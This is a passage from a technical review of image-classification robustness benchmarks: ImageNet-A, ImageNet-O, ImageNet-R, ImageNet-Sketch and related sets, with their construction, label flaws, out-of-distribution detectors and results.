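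Cropping also enlarges the object, because the network stretches its input to a fixed size. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by giving ResNet-50 the crops at roughly the size the object had in the uncropped picture. Accuracy was 16.94%, compared with 25.17% on the enlarged crops, so about two thirds of the gain from cropping came from removing the background and the rest from enlargement. Size mattered most for tiny objects. In the 868 pictures where the object's longer side was at most an eighth of the standard input width, doubling the input size of the crops raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

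### ImageNet-A-Plus and a test on people

To study the objects with less interference from their surroundings, Li and colleagues built a new set, ImageNet-A-Plus. They removed pictures in which the object filled less than an eighth of the average share of the frame for its class in ImageNet, and every picture that ResNet-50 recognised once it was cropped. They then trimmed the background of the remaining 3,286 images until the object filled about as much of the frame as is usual for its class, such as 12% for a volleyball and 68% for a red fox.

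| Network | Original versions of the 3,286 images | ImageNet-A-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 4.90% | 10.47% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.23% | 13.39% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 9.59% | 19.72% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 28.61% | 36.33% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 35.48% | 49.57% |

The remaining mistakes look like those caused by loose concepts in the original set. Classifiers labelled a chameleon as a lynx, a red fox as a flamingo, and ordinary shoes as cowboy boots.

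Four adults aged 20 to 24 then learned the 200 classes from 600 training photographs. They had to label at least 90% of 200 ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly to continue, and two failed. The other two labelled the same 600 random images from ImageNet-A-Plus and could look back at the training photographs, though they rarely did. They scored 79.5% and 76.7%.

Those scores are well below the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for ImageNet-A. This set is harder, since ResNet-50 misclassified its pictures even after cropping, and the participants had only just learned the classes. Both people were right on 384 of the 600 images, only one was right on 169, and both were wrong on 47. If their errors were unrelated, both would have missed about 29 images, so some images were probably hard for anyone. But at least one person recognised 553 images, or 92%, which suggests that many of the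 individual errors were lapses.

The best network trailed these two people by 27 to 30 points on pictures with a normal amount of background. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the objects themselves, for example to occlusion or unusual angles. The networks also did worse on the images people found harder. Two screened participants are a small sample, and all the networks date from 2021 or earlier.

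### How much the right zoom recovers

Taesiri and colleagues tested how well a classifier could do with the best framing of each picture. They resized each picture to 36 scales and cut crops at nine positions from each, making 324 versions. A picture counted as solved if the model labelled at least one version correctly. They also reported results for the set of 36 crops that together solved the most pictures for each model and dataset.

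| Model | One standard crop | Any of 36 crops | Any of 324 crops | Most confident zoomed-in crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.75% | 31.37% | 42.23% | 4.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 55.68% | 66.68% | 16.11% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 9.64% | 68.43% | 78.03% | 24.69% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.28% | 97.16% | 98.45% | 76.57% |

The two middle columns are very generous upper bounds, because knowing which crop worked requires knowing the answer. Guessing at random 324 times among 200 classes would hit the right one about 80% of the time, which is better than ResNet-50 did. With 36 guesses the figure is about 17%, so the 36-crop column is more informative, although the researchers used the labels to pick those crops.

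The method in the last column needs no labels. The model classifies many zoomed-in crops, and its answer is the class with the highest probability in any of them. This raises ResNet-50's accuracy by 16 points, and a more heavily augmented ResNet-50 rises from 16.62% to 29.65%. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, however, the standard ResNet-50 loses 2.5 points.

Part of the gain comes from the fact that objects in ImageNet-A tend to sit near the centre of the image. ResNet-50's best-case accuracy on ImageNet-A is about 25 points higher at the central position than at the worst off-centre one, compared with 1 to 5 points on ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Enlarging the picture and cropping to the middle raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. A model that learned to zoom to the centre would therefore climb the ImageNet-A ranking without getting any better at recognising odd-looking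 objects. Zooming in on the centre lowers CLIP's accuracy, however, and Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP may already do something like zooming internally.

ResNet-50 misclassified about a third of the images in ImageNet-A on every one of the 324 crops tried. Framing can't easily explain those failures, at least within this range of crops.

### What stays wrong after zooming

Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from images in several ImageNet-style test sets, choosing those that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in all 324 versions of each image. It includes renditions, sketches and digitally corrupted photographs, so only some of its images are natural adversarial examples. CLIP misclassified only about 116 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 images in every version.

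Wrong labels were a serious problem. The first author flagged 3,133 of 13,630 candidates as ambiguous, and the team removed 2,280 of them after student annotators reviewed them. The team also dropped some overlapping classes, such as "tub" and "bathtub", which left 10,980 images. It estimates that 14.7% of the remaining labels are faulty.

On this set, ResNet-50 scored 14.74% and ViT-B/32 scored 18.52%. CLIP scored 1.86%, which is low because of how the set was built. The best model, an EfficientNet-L2 with 800-pixel inputs, reached 39.00%, compared with 88.40% on ImageNet-1K.

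The team gave GPT-3.5 each pair of correct and predicted labels from EfficientNet-L2's errors and asked whether the confusion was plausible. It classified 39.4% as plausible, such as mistaking a bucket for a barrel, and 60.6% as implausible, such as mistaking a llama for a plectrum. GPT-3.5 was given only the labels, so the llama error would count as implausible even if the picture also contained a plectrum. Faulty labels could account for up to about a quarter of the errors, if every mislabelled image was counted as an error.

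### Labelled causes on ordinary photographs

For *ImageNet-X*, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people label every picture in the ImageNet-1K validation set, not just the ones models got wrong. Annotators compared each picture with three typical ones from its class, which were those that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest confidence. They then marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background, texture or an object in the way.

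For each factor, Idrissi and colleagues compare a model's error rate on the pictures with that factor to its overall error rate:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on pictures with the factor}}{1 - \text{accuracy on all pictures}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. One vision transformer misclassified 16% of pictures overall. Its ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual type or breed within the class) were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it misclassified about a third of the pictures affected by each factor. The pattern was similar across 2,200 models, whatever their architecture or training method.

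Pose and background were by far the most common differences. Annotators marked pose for 80% of the pictures and background for 71%, yet models did comparatively well on both. This need not contradict the ImageNet-A experiments, because the two kinds of study measure different things. In ImageNet-X, a background counts as "different" if it is unlike those in three typical pictures, so it could be an ordinary lawn.

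A ratio also doesn't show how many errors are involved. When Idrissi and colleagues kept only the main factor for each picture, that factor was texture for 283 pictures and background for 14,743. At twice its usual error rate, the transformer would misclassify about 95 of the texture pictures. At a hypothetical 0.8 times its usual rate, it would still misclassify almost 1,900 of the background pictures. Occlusion by another object was the main factor for only 80 pictures, so the ratio for occlusion is based on a few dozen errors at most.

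Idrissi and colleagues also found that the original ImageNet labels are wrong more often on the factors where models do worst, so some of the models' apparent errors may be due to incorrect labels.

### Why fine-tuning didn't help

Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A brought no clear gain on the remaining 20%, where even its top-5 accuracy stayed below 5%. If networks fail because they have learned a few wrong patterns, training on examples of those failures should have helped. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain why it didn't.

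The failures may have too little in common for training on some to help with others. Training on pictures of feeders mistaken for hummingbirds, for example, would not help a network recognize alligators in water. The filtering makes this more likely, because the cap of 15 pictures per confusion removed many of the repeated mistakes that would have been easiest for a network to unlearn.

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognised a quarter of the objects once people had cropped the pictures around them, with no further training. This is evidence against the general explanation that the network's features lack the information needed to recognise these objects. The network may instead have trouble finding the object, which it would hardly learn to do from about 30 uncropped pictures per class.

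The fine-tuning may also have gone badly. The paper doesn't report the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, or the accuracy on the 80% used for training. If the network failed to learn even those pictures, we can learn little about ImageNet-A from the experiment. If it learned them perfectly and still failed on the rest, it had memorised them. Repeating the test with hand-cropped pictures, and with an equal number of ordinary photographs as a control, would help to separate these explanations.

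## Confident answers about unknown objects: ImageNet-O

Unlike ImageNet-A, its companion set from the same paper, ImageNet-O contains photographs of objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes. The classifier still picks one, because softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, so it can indicate an unknown object only by spreading the probability thinly. With 1,000 classes, the top class could get as little as 0.1%.

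Basart says such a warning could let a robot hand over to a human operator, and let a medical system ask for a malformed input to be redone or pass it to a doctor.

### Confidence as an alarm

An anomaly score is a number that should be higher for unknown objects than for known ones. The standard baseline is the negative of the classifier's confidence:

$$a(x) = -\max_i p_i(x)$$

A picture with a top probability of 0.95 gets an anomaly score of −0.95 and one with 0.30 gets −0.30, so the second counts as more anomalous. The user picks a threshold and treats every picture scoring above it as unknown.

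This maximum-softmax score works poorly with long class lists. ImageNet-1K has many classes that look alike, and Basart points out that a classifier spreads its probability among them even for an ordinary picture. If it splits all its probability for a dog evenly among three terrier breeds, its confidence is about 0.33, and the dog looks as anomalous as a strange object.

Softmax also discards information about how strongly the image matched any class. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 for cow, sheep and camel give "cow" a probability of 0.867, and so do scores of −5, −7 and −9. Another detector, MaxLogit, uses the highest raw score instead, which separates these two cases.

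### Precision, recall and the chance level

Hendrycks and colleagues tested detectors on a mixture of 2,000 ImageNet-O images and the 10,000 ordinary validation photographs of 200 known classes. For any threshold,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{unknown images flagged}}{\text{all images flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{unknown images flagged}}{\text{all unknown images}}$$

Lowering the threshold raises recall from 0 to 1 but usually reduces precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises this trade-off in one number. A common way to compute it is to rank the images from most to least anomalous and average the precision at each unknown image's position.

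If the anomaly scores are random, unknown images make up about the same share of the flagged images as of the whole mixture at any threshold. Precision is then $2{,}000 / 12{,}000$, or 16.67%, at every level of recall, so the area under the precision-recall curve is also 16.67%.

Here is a small invented case with the same proportions, 2 unknown images among 12:

| Ranks of the two unknown images | Precision at the first | Precision at the second | AUPR |
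|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/1 | 2/2 | 100% |
| 1 and 4 | 1/1 | 2/4 | 75% |
| 11 and 12 | 1/11 | 2/12 | 12.9% |

Even the worst possible ranking doesn't score zero. With 2,000 and 10,000 images it scores about 8.8%.

### Building ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues started from ImageNet-22K, the full ImageNet database, and removed everything that belongs to ImageNet-1K. They ran a ResNet-50 on the rest and kept the images it assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence. From these they picked 2,000 visually clear images by hand. The images' actual classes include "photosphere" and "verdigris".

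They used ImageNet-22K so that only the objects would change. Earlier tests had used textures, scenes or synthetic blobs as the unknown pictures, and a detector can spot some of those from fine local detail alone. ImageNet-22K came from the same collection process as ImageNet-1K, so its photographs look much like the ones the classifier was trained on. For example, its Tyrannosaurus rex pictures resemble the triceratops pictures in ImageNet-1K.

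### Scores up to 2021

These are maximum-softmax results from the paper. Apart from the two ResNet-50s with extra pretraining, the models trained only on ImageNet-1K.

| Model | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on scene photographs | 14.88% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.11% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.20% |
| *Random scores* | *16.67%* |
| ResNet-152 | 18.00% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 21.86% |
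| Res2Net-152 (v1b) | 23.90% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

ResNet-50 scored slightly below chance. DeiT-base scored above chance, but only by about a tenth of the gap between chance and a perfect score. The improvement was smaller than on ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50 scored 2.17% and DeiT-base scored 28.2%.

Other detectors didn't help. A network with an extra branch trained to estimate the network's confidence scored 14.3%, about two points below the baseline. Training a ResNet-50 to predict how far an image has been rotated left its score at 16.2%, though the same training had helped on other near-miss anomalies. MaxLogit was slightly worse on average across more than ten models, moving DenseNet-121 from 16.1% to 15.8% and one large ResNeXt from 20.5% to 20.6%. Basart's thesis still recommends MaxLogit as a stronger baseline for large class lists because it did better on other unknown sets.

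### Calibration on hard images

A classifier is calibrated if the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues measure departures from this on ImageNet-A with the $\ell_2$ calibration error. If $c$ is the confidence of an answer and $\text{acc}(c)$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the error is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(c - \text{acc}(c))^2\big]}$$

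Calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. For example, a model with 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A and an average confidence of 40% (an invented figure) has a calibration error of at least 38 percentage points.

Filtering makes such numbers hard to interpret. If the filter model is perfectly calibrated on the unfiltered downloads, 40% of the labels it gives with 60% confidence are wrong. The filter keeps only the pictures the model got wrong, so on the finished set the model's accuracy at 60% confidence is zero and it looks badly overconfident. Models that make similar errors will also look overconfident, but less so. ImageNet-O has the same problem because its makers deliberately looked for confident answers.

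Hendrycks and colleagues also report a measure that depends only on the order of the confidences. For every possible share of the pictures, they compute the classifier's accuracy on the share it is most confident about, then average the results. A classifier whose mistakes are mostly on the pictures it is least confident about does well on this measure, even if its percentages are far too high.

### Does the filter handicap one detector?

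ImageNet-O contains the pictures on which one network's maximum-softmax score failed. This selection should disadvantage detectors that use the same score, much as ImageNet-A disadvantages models resembling ResNet-50. The early results show little evidence of this disadvantage, because MaxLogit uses a different score and did no better. But a picture with high softmax confidence may well have a high raw score too, so MaxLogit isn't a very independent check.

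The filter makes the maximum-softmax score look worse than it is. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) selected pictures of unknown objects without using a classifier. They report AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly drawn known picture as more familiar than a randomly drawn unknown one. Chance is 50%, whatever the ratio of known to unknown pictures. The maximum-softmax score averaged 79.8% across 13 convolutional networks. Confidence therefore helps distinguish unknown objects from known ones, and the near-chance scores on ImageNet-O are due in large part to how its pictures were chosen.

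### Known objects among the unknown

Some of the supposedly unknown objects in ImageNet-O belong to ImageNet-1K classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen test sets. Excluding unclear images, they found ImageNet-1K objects in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O sample. The rate was above 50% for three of the other sets.

Part of the problem is that some of the unknown classes overlap with known ones. ImageNet-O treats "pickle" and "analytical balance" as unknown, although ImageNet-1K has "cucumber" and "scale". Yang and colleagues also cite "pastry dough", which falls under the known class "dough". In other pictures, a known object appears beside the unknown one or in the background.

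These pictures penalise better models. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognises the pole, which is a known class, with high confidence, so the test marks it wrong. ResNet-50 misses the pole and gives low confidence to every class, so the test marks it right.

We can estimate how much this matters from more recent figures. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports FPR@95, the share of unknown pictures that a detector accepts when its threshold lets 95% of known pictures through. Lower is better, and chance is 95%. With the best detector for EVA02-L, a large transformer, FPR@95 was 18.0% on the full ImageNet-O and 12.3% on 309 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had found clean. If about 80% of the full set is clean, clean images account for 9.8 of the 18.0 points. The other 8.2 points,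 or 45% of the recorded mistakes, would come from pictures that contain a known object. With only 309 clean images, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

### Two cleaner sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid this. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, mostly species from iNaturalist, and they checked every image themselves. To help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they displayed a transformer's top five predictions next to each image. They also interpreted the class definitions broadly. For example, ImageNet-1K's orangutan class has the Latin name of only the Bornean species, but they still wouldn't count a Sumatran orangutan as unknown.

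Their strongest combination of model and detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as known objects, usually classifying them as sea lions, a mistake people might also make. It also accepted 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos.

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet database. It has 31,807 images in 637 classes. They removed any class above or below a known class in the WordNet hierarchy, and everything under "organism", where the hierarchy is unreliable. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, which rules out pairs like viola and violin. They spent another 6 hours removing mislabelled images.

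On this set, newer detectors beat the maximum-softmax score by less than one point of AUROC. Some had beaten it by three to five points on an older set whose photographs came from a different source, so they had probably been detecting differences in the photographs rather than in the objects.

Detectors show the same weakness on renditions. Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on separating ImageNet-R's renditions of known classes from photographs of unknown classes. All nine scored below 50%, meaning they tended to rate the renditions as more unfamiliar than the photographs. The maximum-softmax score got 48.0%, and Energy, which sums over all the raw scores, got 38.9%.

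### Classes seen in pretraining

Hendrycks and colleagues advise testing only models trained on ImageNet-1K, because ImageNet-O is trivial for models trained on ImageNet-22K. Few current models meet this condition. Of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, only ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

But "trivial" seems too strong. The ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes scored only 21.86%. This may be because a model that has learned a class won't necessarily reject it later. A transformer that still had its 21,000-class output classified 92% of the fur seal images as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. The strongest detector in the study also used a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but with a 1,000-class output, and it accepted nearly all of the fur seal images as known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues also checked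 whether this pretraining helped most on the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K, and saw no substantial difference.

### Detectors that use features

The detectors that do best now mostly ignore softmax and use the feature vector $h$ instead. The Mahalanobis detector computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each known class from the training images, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary around those averages. Its anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class:

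$$a(x) = \min_c \,(h - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

Dividing by the usual variation gives more weight to deviations in directions where features vary little. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) first rescales every feature vector to length 1, which improved the method consistently across many models.

Rozumnyi and colleagues combined eight classifiers with 21 detectors. The table gives the lowest FPR@95 that any detector achieved for five of those classifiers. Picking the best detector separately for each test set makes all the results look better than they would in practice, because a user wouldn't know in advance which detector to choose.

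| Model | Training besides ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-O | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 69.2% | 59.4% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 31.9% | 24.2% | 69.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, frozen, with a linear probe | about 1.7 billion images without labels | 30.6% | 18.1% | 64.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | ImageNet-21K | 22.7% | 17.0% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | ImageNet-21K | 18.0% | 16.9% | 65.0% |

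Results on ImageNet-O have improved greatly since ResNet-50, and some of the remaining errors are due to flaws in the test. However, the performance of feature-based detectors depends heavily on pretraining. On the 13 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 64.8% for the Mahalanobis detector, 15 points below the maximum-softmax score. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, with one such network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every plain black, white or grey image as a known object, while the maximum-softmax score accepted none of them.

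The last column covers a new set that Rozumnyi and colleagues took from ImageNet-1K's validation images. A 2026 relabelling project had failed to assign 2,597 of these images to any class. Annotators checked each one using reverse image search and descriptions written by GPT-5.4, and agreed on a label outside ImageNet-1K's classes for 655. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". These pictures are hard for people too, since ImageNet's voters had accepted them as members of a known class, and more than half show close relatives of that class. A high error rate here is therefore less alarming than confidently calling a T. rex a triceratops.

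### Detectors built on CLIP

A contrastive image-text model can use the softmax over its class descriptions as a confidence in the usual way. In 2023 Bitterwolf and colleagues found this uncompetitive with ordinary ImageNet classifiers on NINCO. A later method, NegLabel, adds "negative" names for things outside the known classes and measures what share of the total similarity goes to the known names. If $a(x,t)$ is the exponential of the cosine similarity between image and name divided by the temperature, the score for an image is

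$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} a(x, t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x, t_c) + \sum_{m} a(x, \hat{t}_m)}$$

where the $t_c$ are the known names and the $\hat{t}_m$ the negative ones. A low score means "unknown".

In a made-up example, a photograph of a teapot has similarities of 0.20 to "cow", 0.19 to "sheep" and 0.17 to "camel". At a temperature of 0.01, softmax gives "cow" a probability of 0.71. If the negative list contains "teapot", with a similarity of 0.28, the three animals' combined probability drops to about 0.05%, and the detector rejects the picture.

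Everything depends on whether the list contains a suitable name. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists, and these are average FPR@95 values over eight image-text models:

| Negative names | ImageNet-O | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| None (maximum softmax) | 60.8% | 79.7% |
| 5,000 WordNet entries unlike any known class | 57.6% | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of known classes, written by GPT-5.4 | 53.4% | 58.6% |
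| Both lists | 47.6% | 58.8% |
| The true names of the unknown objects | 19.0% | 13.8% |

CLIP-style detectors look far better on easier images. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 23.80% for NegLabel on plants, scenes and textures, and 1.12% on plants alone.

They also don't carry over well to other tasks. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors with each of 17 datasets as the known classes, and every detector exceeded 80% FPR@95 on at least one dataset. Compared with the plain softmax score, NegLabel was 13.1 points better when the known classes were ImageNet's and 38.4 points worse when they were handwritten digits. Its method for choosing negative names picked almost the same WordNet entries both times.

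### What "unknown" means for a model trained on the web

For a classifier trained only on ImageNet-1K, T. rex is unknown in two senses. It isn't on the list of possible answers, and the training set has no class for it. A model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images has very likely been trained on many images of T. rex, so it is unknown only in the sense that it isn't among the 1,000 names someone typed in as possible answers.

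The bottom row of the last table supports this reading. Once researchers supplied the true names, the same models with the same image vectors rejected most of the pictures they had been accepting. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' representations are good enough and that the list of negative names limits performance. The method isn't practical for detection, since anyone who knew the names in advance could add them as classes. But the result means that a poor score on ImageNet-O is weak evidence that a web-trained model can't tell the objects apart.

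The narrower question still matters in practice, because a system that sorts pictures into fixed categories has to do something with a picture that fits none of them, however much data its model was trained on. ImageNet-O can't test how a web-trained model handles truly new objects, because its pictures came from the web. That test would need objects that nobody had photographed when the training images were collected.

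Some researchers avoid the problem by replacing the detection of unknown classes with failure detection, in which the detector should flag any object the model gets wrong, whether new or familiar. Yang and colleagues also scored their detectors on this task, using ordinary ImageNet photographs mixed with ImageNet-OOD. The maximum-softmax score came first with an AUROC of 86.9%, and the best of the eight alternatives reached 84.8%. MaxLogit had been slightly better at spotting new classes, but it ranked the new objects no lower than the maximum-softmax score did. Its advantage came from giving higher scores to familiar objects that the classifier had mislabelled, which makes those errors harder to catch.

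## Sketches, paintings and cartoons as tests of object recognition

A classifier's mistake on a rendition counts as a natural failure only if people recognise the picture easily. People easily recognise most drawings used in experiments, but they often struggle with hurried doodles.

### How well people recognise drawings

Hendrycks and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologists Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju, published in 1988, to justify testing classifiers on renditions. People saw slides of common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds. Each object came in two versions, a professional colour photograph and a simplified line drawing of its main parts. In three experiments people named the object, and in a fourth they judged whether it matched a given name. According to Biederman (1987), people responded 11 milliseconds faster to the photographs but with a 3.9% higher error rate, so neither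 kind of picture had a clear advantage overall.

Biederman and Ju also tested whether colour helps more when it is typical of the object, as with bananas, than when the object can be any colour, as with chairs. Photographs gave the typically coloured objects no extra advantage. Biederman took this as support for his theory that people first recognise an object from its edges, which show how a few simple solid parts are arranged. He limited the finding to pictures with high-contrast edges, since colour and texture could help where edges are hard to make out.

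Colour and texture mattered more in other experiments. *The effects of surface detail on object categorization and naming* (1989) reports that the right colours and photographic detail both helped people name objects. The effects tended to be larger for classes whose members have similar structures. This probably matters for ImageNet-1K's many dog breeds, because a drawing may leave out the coat that distinguishes one breed from another.

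In *The roles of edge-based and surface-based information in the dynamic neural representation*, Yao, Fu and Liu (2023) recorded electrical brain activity while people looked at pictures of animals, tools and fruits. Between 175 and 305 milliseconds after a picture appeared, line drawings and colour photographs evoked similar activity.

In *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, Hochberg and Brooks (1962) examined whether people have to learn to recognize objects in pictures. They studied one boy whose parents taught him words using only toys and other solid objects. His parents kept pictures away from him as far as they could and never named one in his hearing. At 19 months he began to seek pictures out. He glimpsed a horse on television and shouted "dog", and his parents could no longer keep pictures from him.

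The researchers then handed him 21 cards with drawings and photographs of things such as a car, a shoe and a doll. With one exception, he saw the outline drawing of an object before any photograph of it, so he couldn't carry the answer over from the photograph. Two judges who had not been present listened to the tapes. They knew the eight possible words and had to work out from the boy's speech which object he was looking at. For the line drawings, the probability that their answers would match the actual pictures this well by chance was well under 1%.

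The boy had seen some pictures, including roadside billboards, a Japanese print on a wall and a decal of babies on his high chair. Hochberg and Brooks therefore claim only that one child could recognise outline drawings without instruction. Deregowski (1972), however, draws on experiments in Africa in *Pictorial Perception and Culture* to argue that perceiving pictures requires some form of learning. The two positions are compatible if simple outlines need little or no teaching and other conventions of drawing need more. The boy recognised drawings after training on real objects alone, and ImageNet-Sketch tests classifiers trained on photographs in roughly the same way.

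### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch to match the ImageNet-1K validation set, with 50 pictures for each of the 1,000 classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, limited the results to black and white, and took 100 per class. They then deleted by hand any pictures that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If a class had fewer than 50 pictures left, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50, so the set has fewer independent pictures than its size suggests.

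AlexNet, the older convolutional network, classified 12.04% of the sketches correctly. Some of its errors look as if it had matched one part of the drawing and ignored the rest. It labelled a stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as a safety pin and an Afghan hound as a mop. Wang and colleagues suspect that it was responding to the curve of the stethoscope, part of the tricycle's frame and the hound's fur, but they didn't test this.

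They tried to prevent such errors by attaching small extra classifiers to an early layer of the network, each predicting the class from the features at a single position. They then trained the network to make these local predictions fail while still classifying the whole picture correctly, which should force it to combine evidence from several regions. This raised accuracy to only 13.06%. The retrained network correctly classified 1,617 sketches that AlexNet had missed, but misclassified 1,098 that AlexNet had got right, including keyboards with missing keys, which it classified as crossword puzzles.

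Changing the training pictures worked better. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020), the researchers passed training photographs through filters with random weights, which scramble fine texture and colour but leave larger shapes in place. An AlexNet trained this way correctly labelled 18.09% of sketches, compared with 10.28% without the filters and 17.62% with style-transfer training.

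### ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R covers a broader range of depictions, with 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes. Hendrycks and colleagues collected them mainly from Flickr, searching for class names combined with words such as "origami", "tattoo", "embroidery", "graffiti", "plush object" and "video game". For a query like "lighthouse cartoon", Mechanical Turk workers selected the pictures that showed a lighthouse. Graduate students then checked every label and removed pictures that showed more than one class.

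Hendrycks and colleagues chose classes so that renditions would be easy to find ("strawberry" rather than "radiator") and mistakes would be glaring. They only partly achieved the second aim. The published list of 200 classes includes 31 dog breeds, among them whippet and Italian greyhound, and few people could tell cartoons of those two apart. The paper reports no human accuracy on ImageNet-R, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors people would also make.

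No classifier was used to choose the pictures in ImageNet-R, so ResNet-50's score on them, unlike its score on ImageNet-A, fairly measures its performance on the collection.

ImageNet-R also includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Hendrycks and colleagues left out mirrored duplicates, completely black pictures and the whole "pirate ship" class, which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. The paper doesn't give the number of sketches included, but with about 50 for each of ImageNet-R's 200 classes, they can make up at most about 10,000 of its 30,000 renditions. Because the two test sets share images, a method's improvements on both are not fully independent results.

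### The first scores and DeepAugment

The error rates below date from 2021 or earlier. "Ordinary photographs" means ImageNet validation pictures of the same 200 classes. The networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K, except where the table lists extra data.

| Network | Errors on ordinary photographs | Errors on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
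| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| with style-transfer training | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% |

A ResNet-50 that mislabels one photograph in thirteen mislabels almost two in three renditions, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons. A bigger network reduces these errors about as much as the data augmentation method AugMix does, while training on ten times as many labelled photographs barely reduces them.

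DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in the same paper, produces strange but recognisable versions of the training photographs. It uses networks that take an image and output an image. One of them, EDSR, normally increases a picture's resolution, and the other, CAE, compresses and reconstructs pictures. DeepAugment breaks these networks on purpose:

1. It picks some random changes to the network's weights, such as setting some to zero, flipping their signs or transposing them.
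2. It sends a clean photograph through the damaged network and also distorts the intermediate signals at random layers.
3. It saves the output, which still shows the object but with odd colours, smears and textures, under the original label.
4. It moves on to the next photograph, with a 5% chance of drawing a new set of weight changes first.

Each of the two networks produces one distorted copy of the whole training set, and the classifier trains on the clean photographs and both copies. An object's surface detail differs across the three versions while its label stays the same, so surface detail predicts the class less reliably and training favors shape more.

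CAE alone brought the error rate on ImageNet-R down to 58.5%, EDSR alone to 60.3%, and both together to 57.8%. The team then replaced them with Noise2Net, a network that has never learned anything. It consists of four blocks that each compute

$$x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon\, f_\Theta(x)$$

where $x$ is the image, $f_\Theta$ is a small convolutional block with random weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a random strength between 0.375 and 0.75. The weights change with every batch of images. This gave 57.6%, and adding it to the other two gave 56.0%. Since a random network did as well as two trained ones, the benefit seems to come from the variety of the distortions and not from anything EDSR or CAE had learned about images.

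Taori and colleagues had concluded that techniques such as data augmentation, which help on artificially corrupted photographs, do little for natural shifts. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix is a counterexample, because it cut errors on renditions by 10.7 percentage points and left errors on ordinary photographs almost unchanged (8.0%, against 7.9% without them).

But the same combination raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 2.2% to 3.9%. ImageNet-21K pretraining added about nine points on ImageNet-A but only about one on ImageNet-R. So the two test sets measure fairly different weaknesses, and a method that fixes one may not help with the other.

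Hendrycks and colleagues also report the gap between the two error rates, which is 56.0 points for ResNet-50 and 45.2 with DeepAugment and AugMix. The gap is a poor measure on its own. Adversarial training has the smallest gap, 43.5 points, only because it triples the errors on ordinary photographs, and it is worse than the plain network on both sets.

### Does a high score mean a grasp of abstraction?

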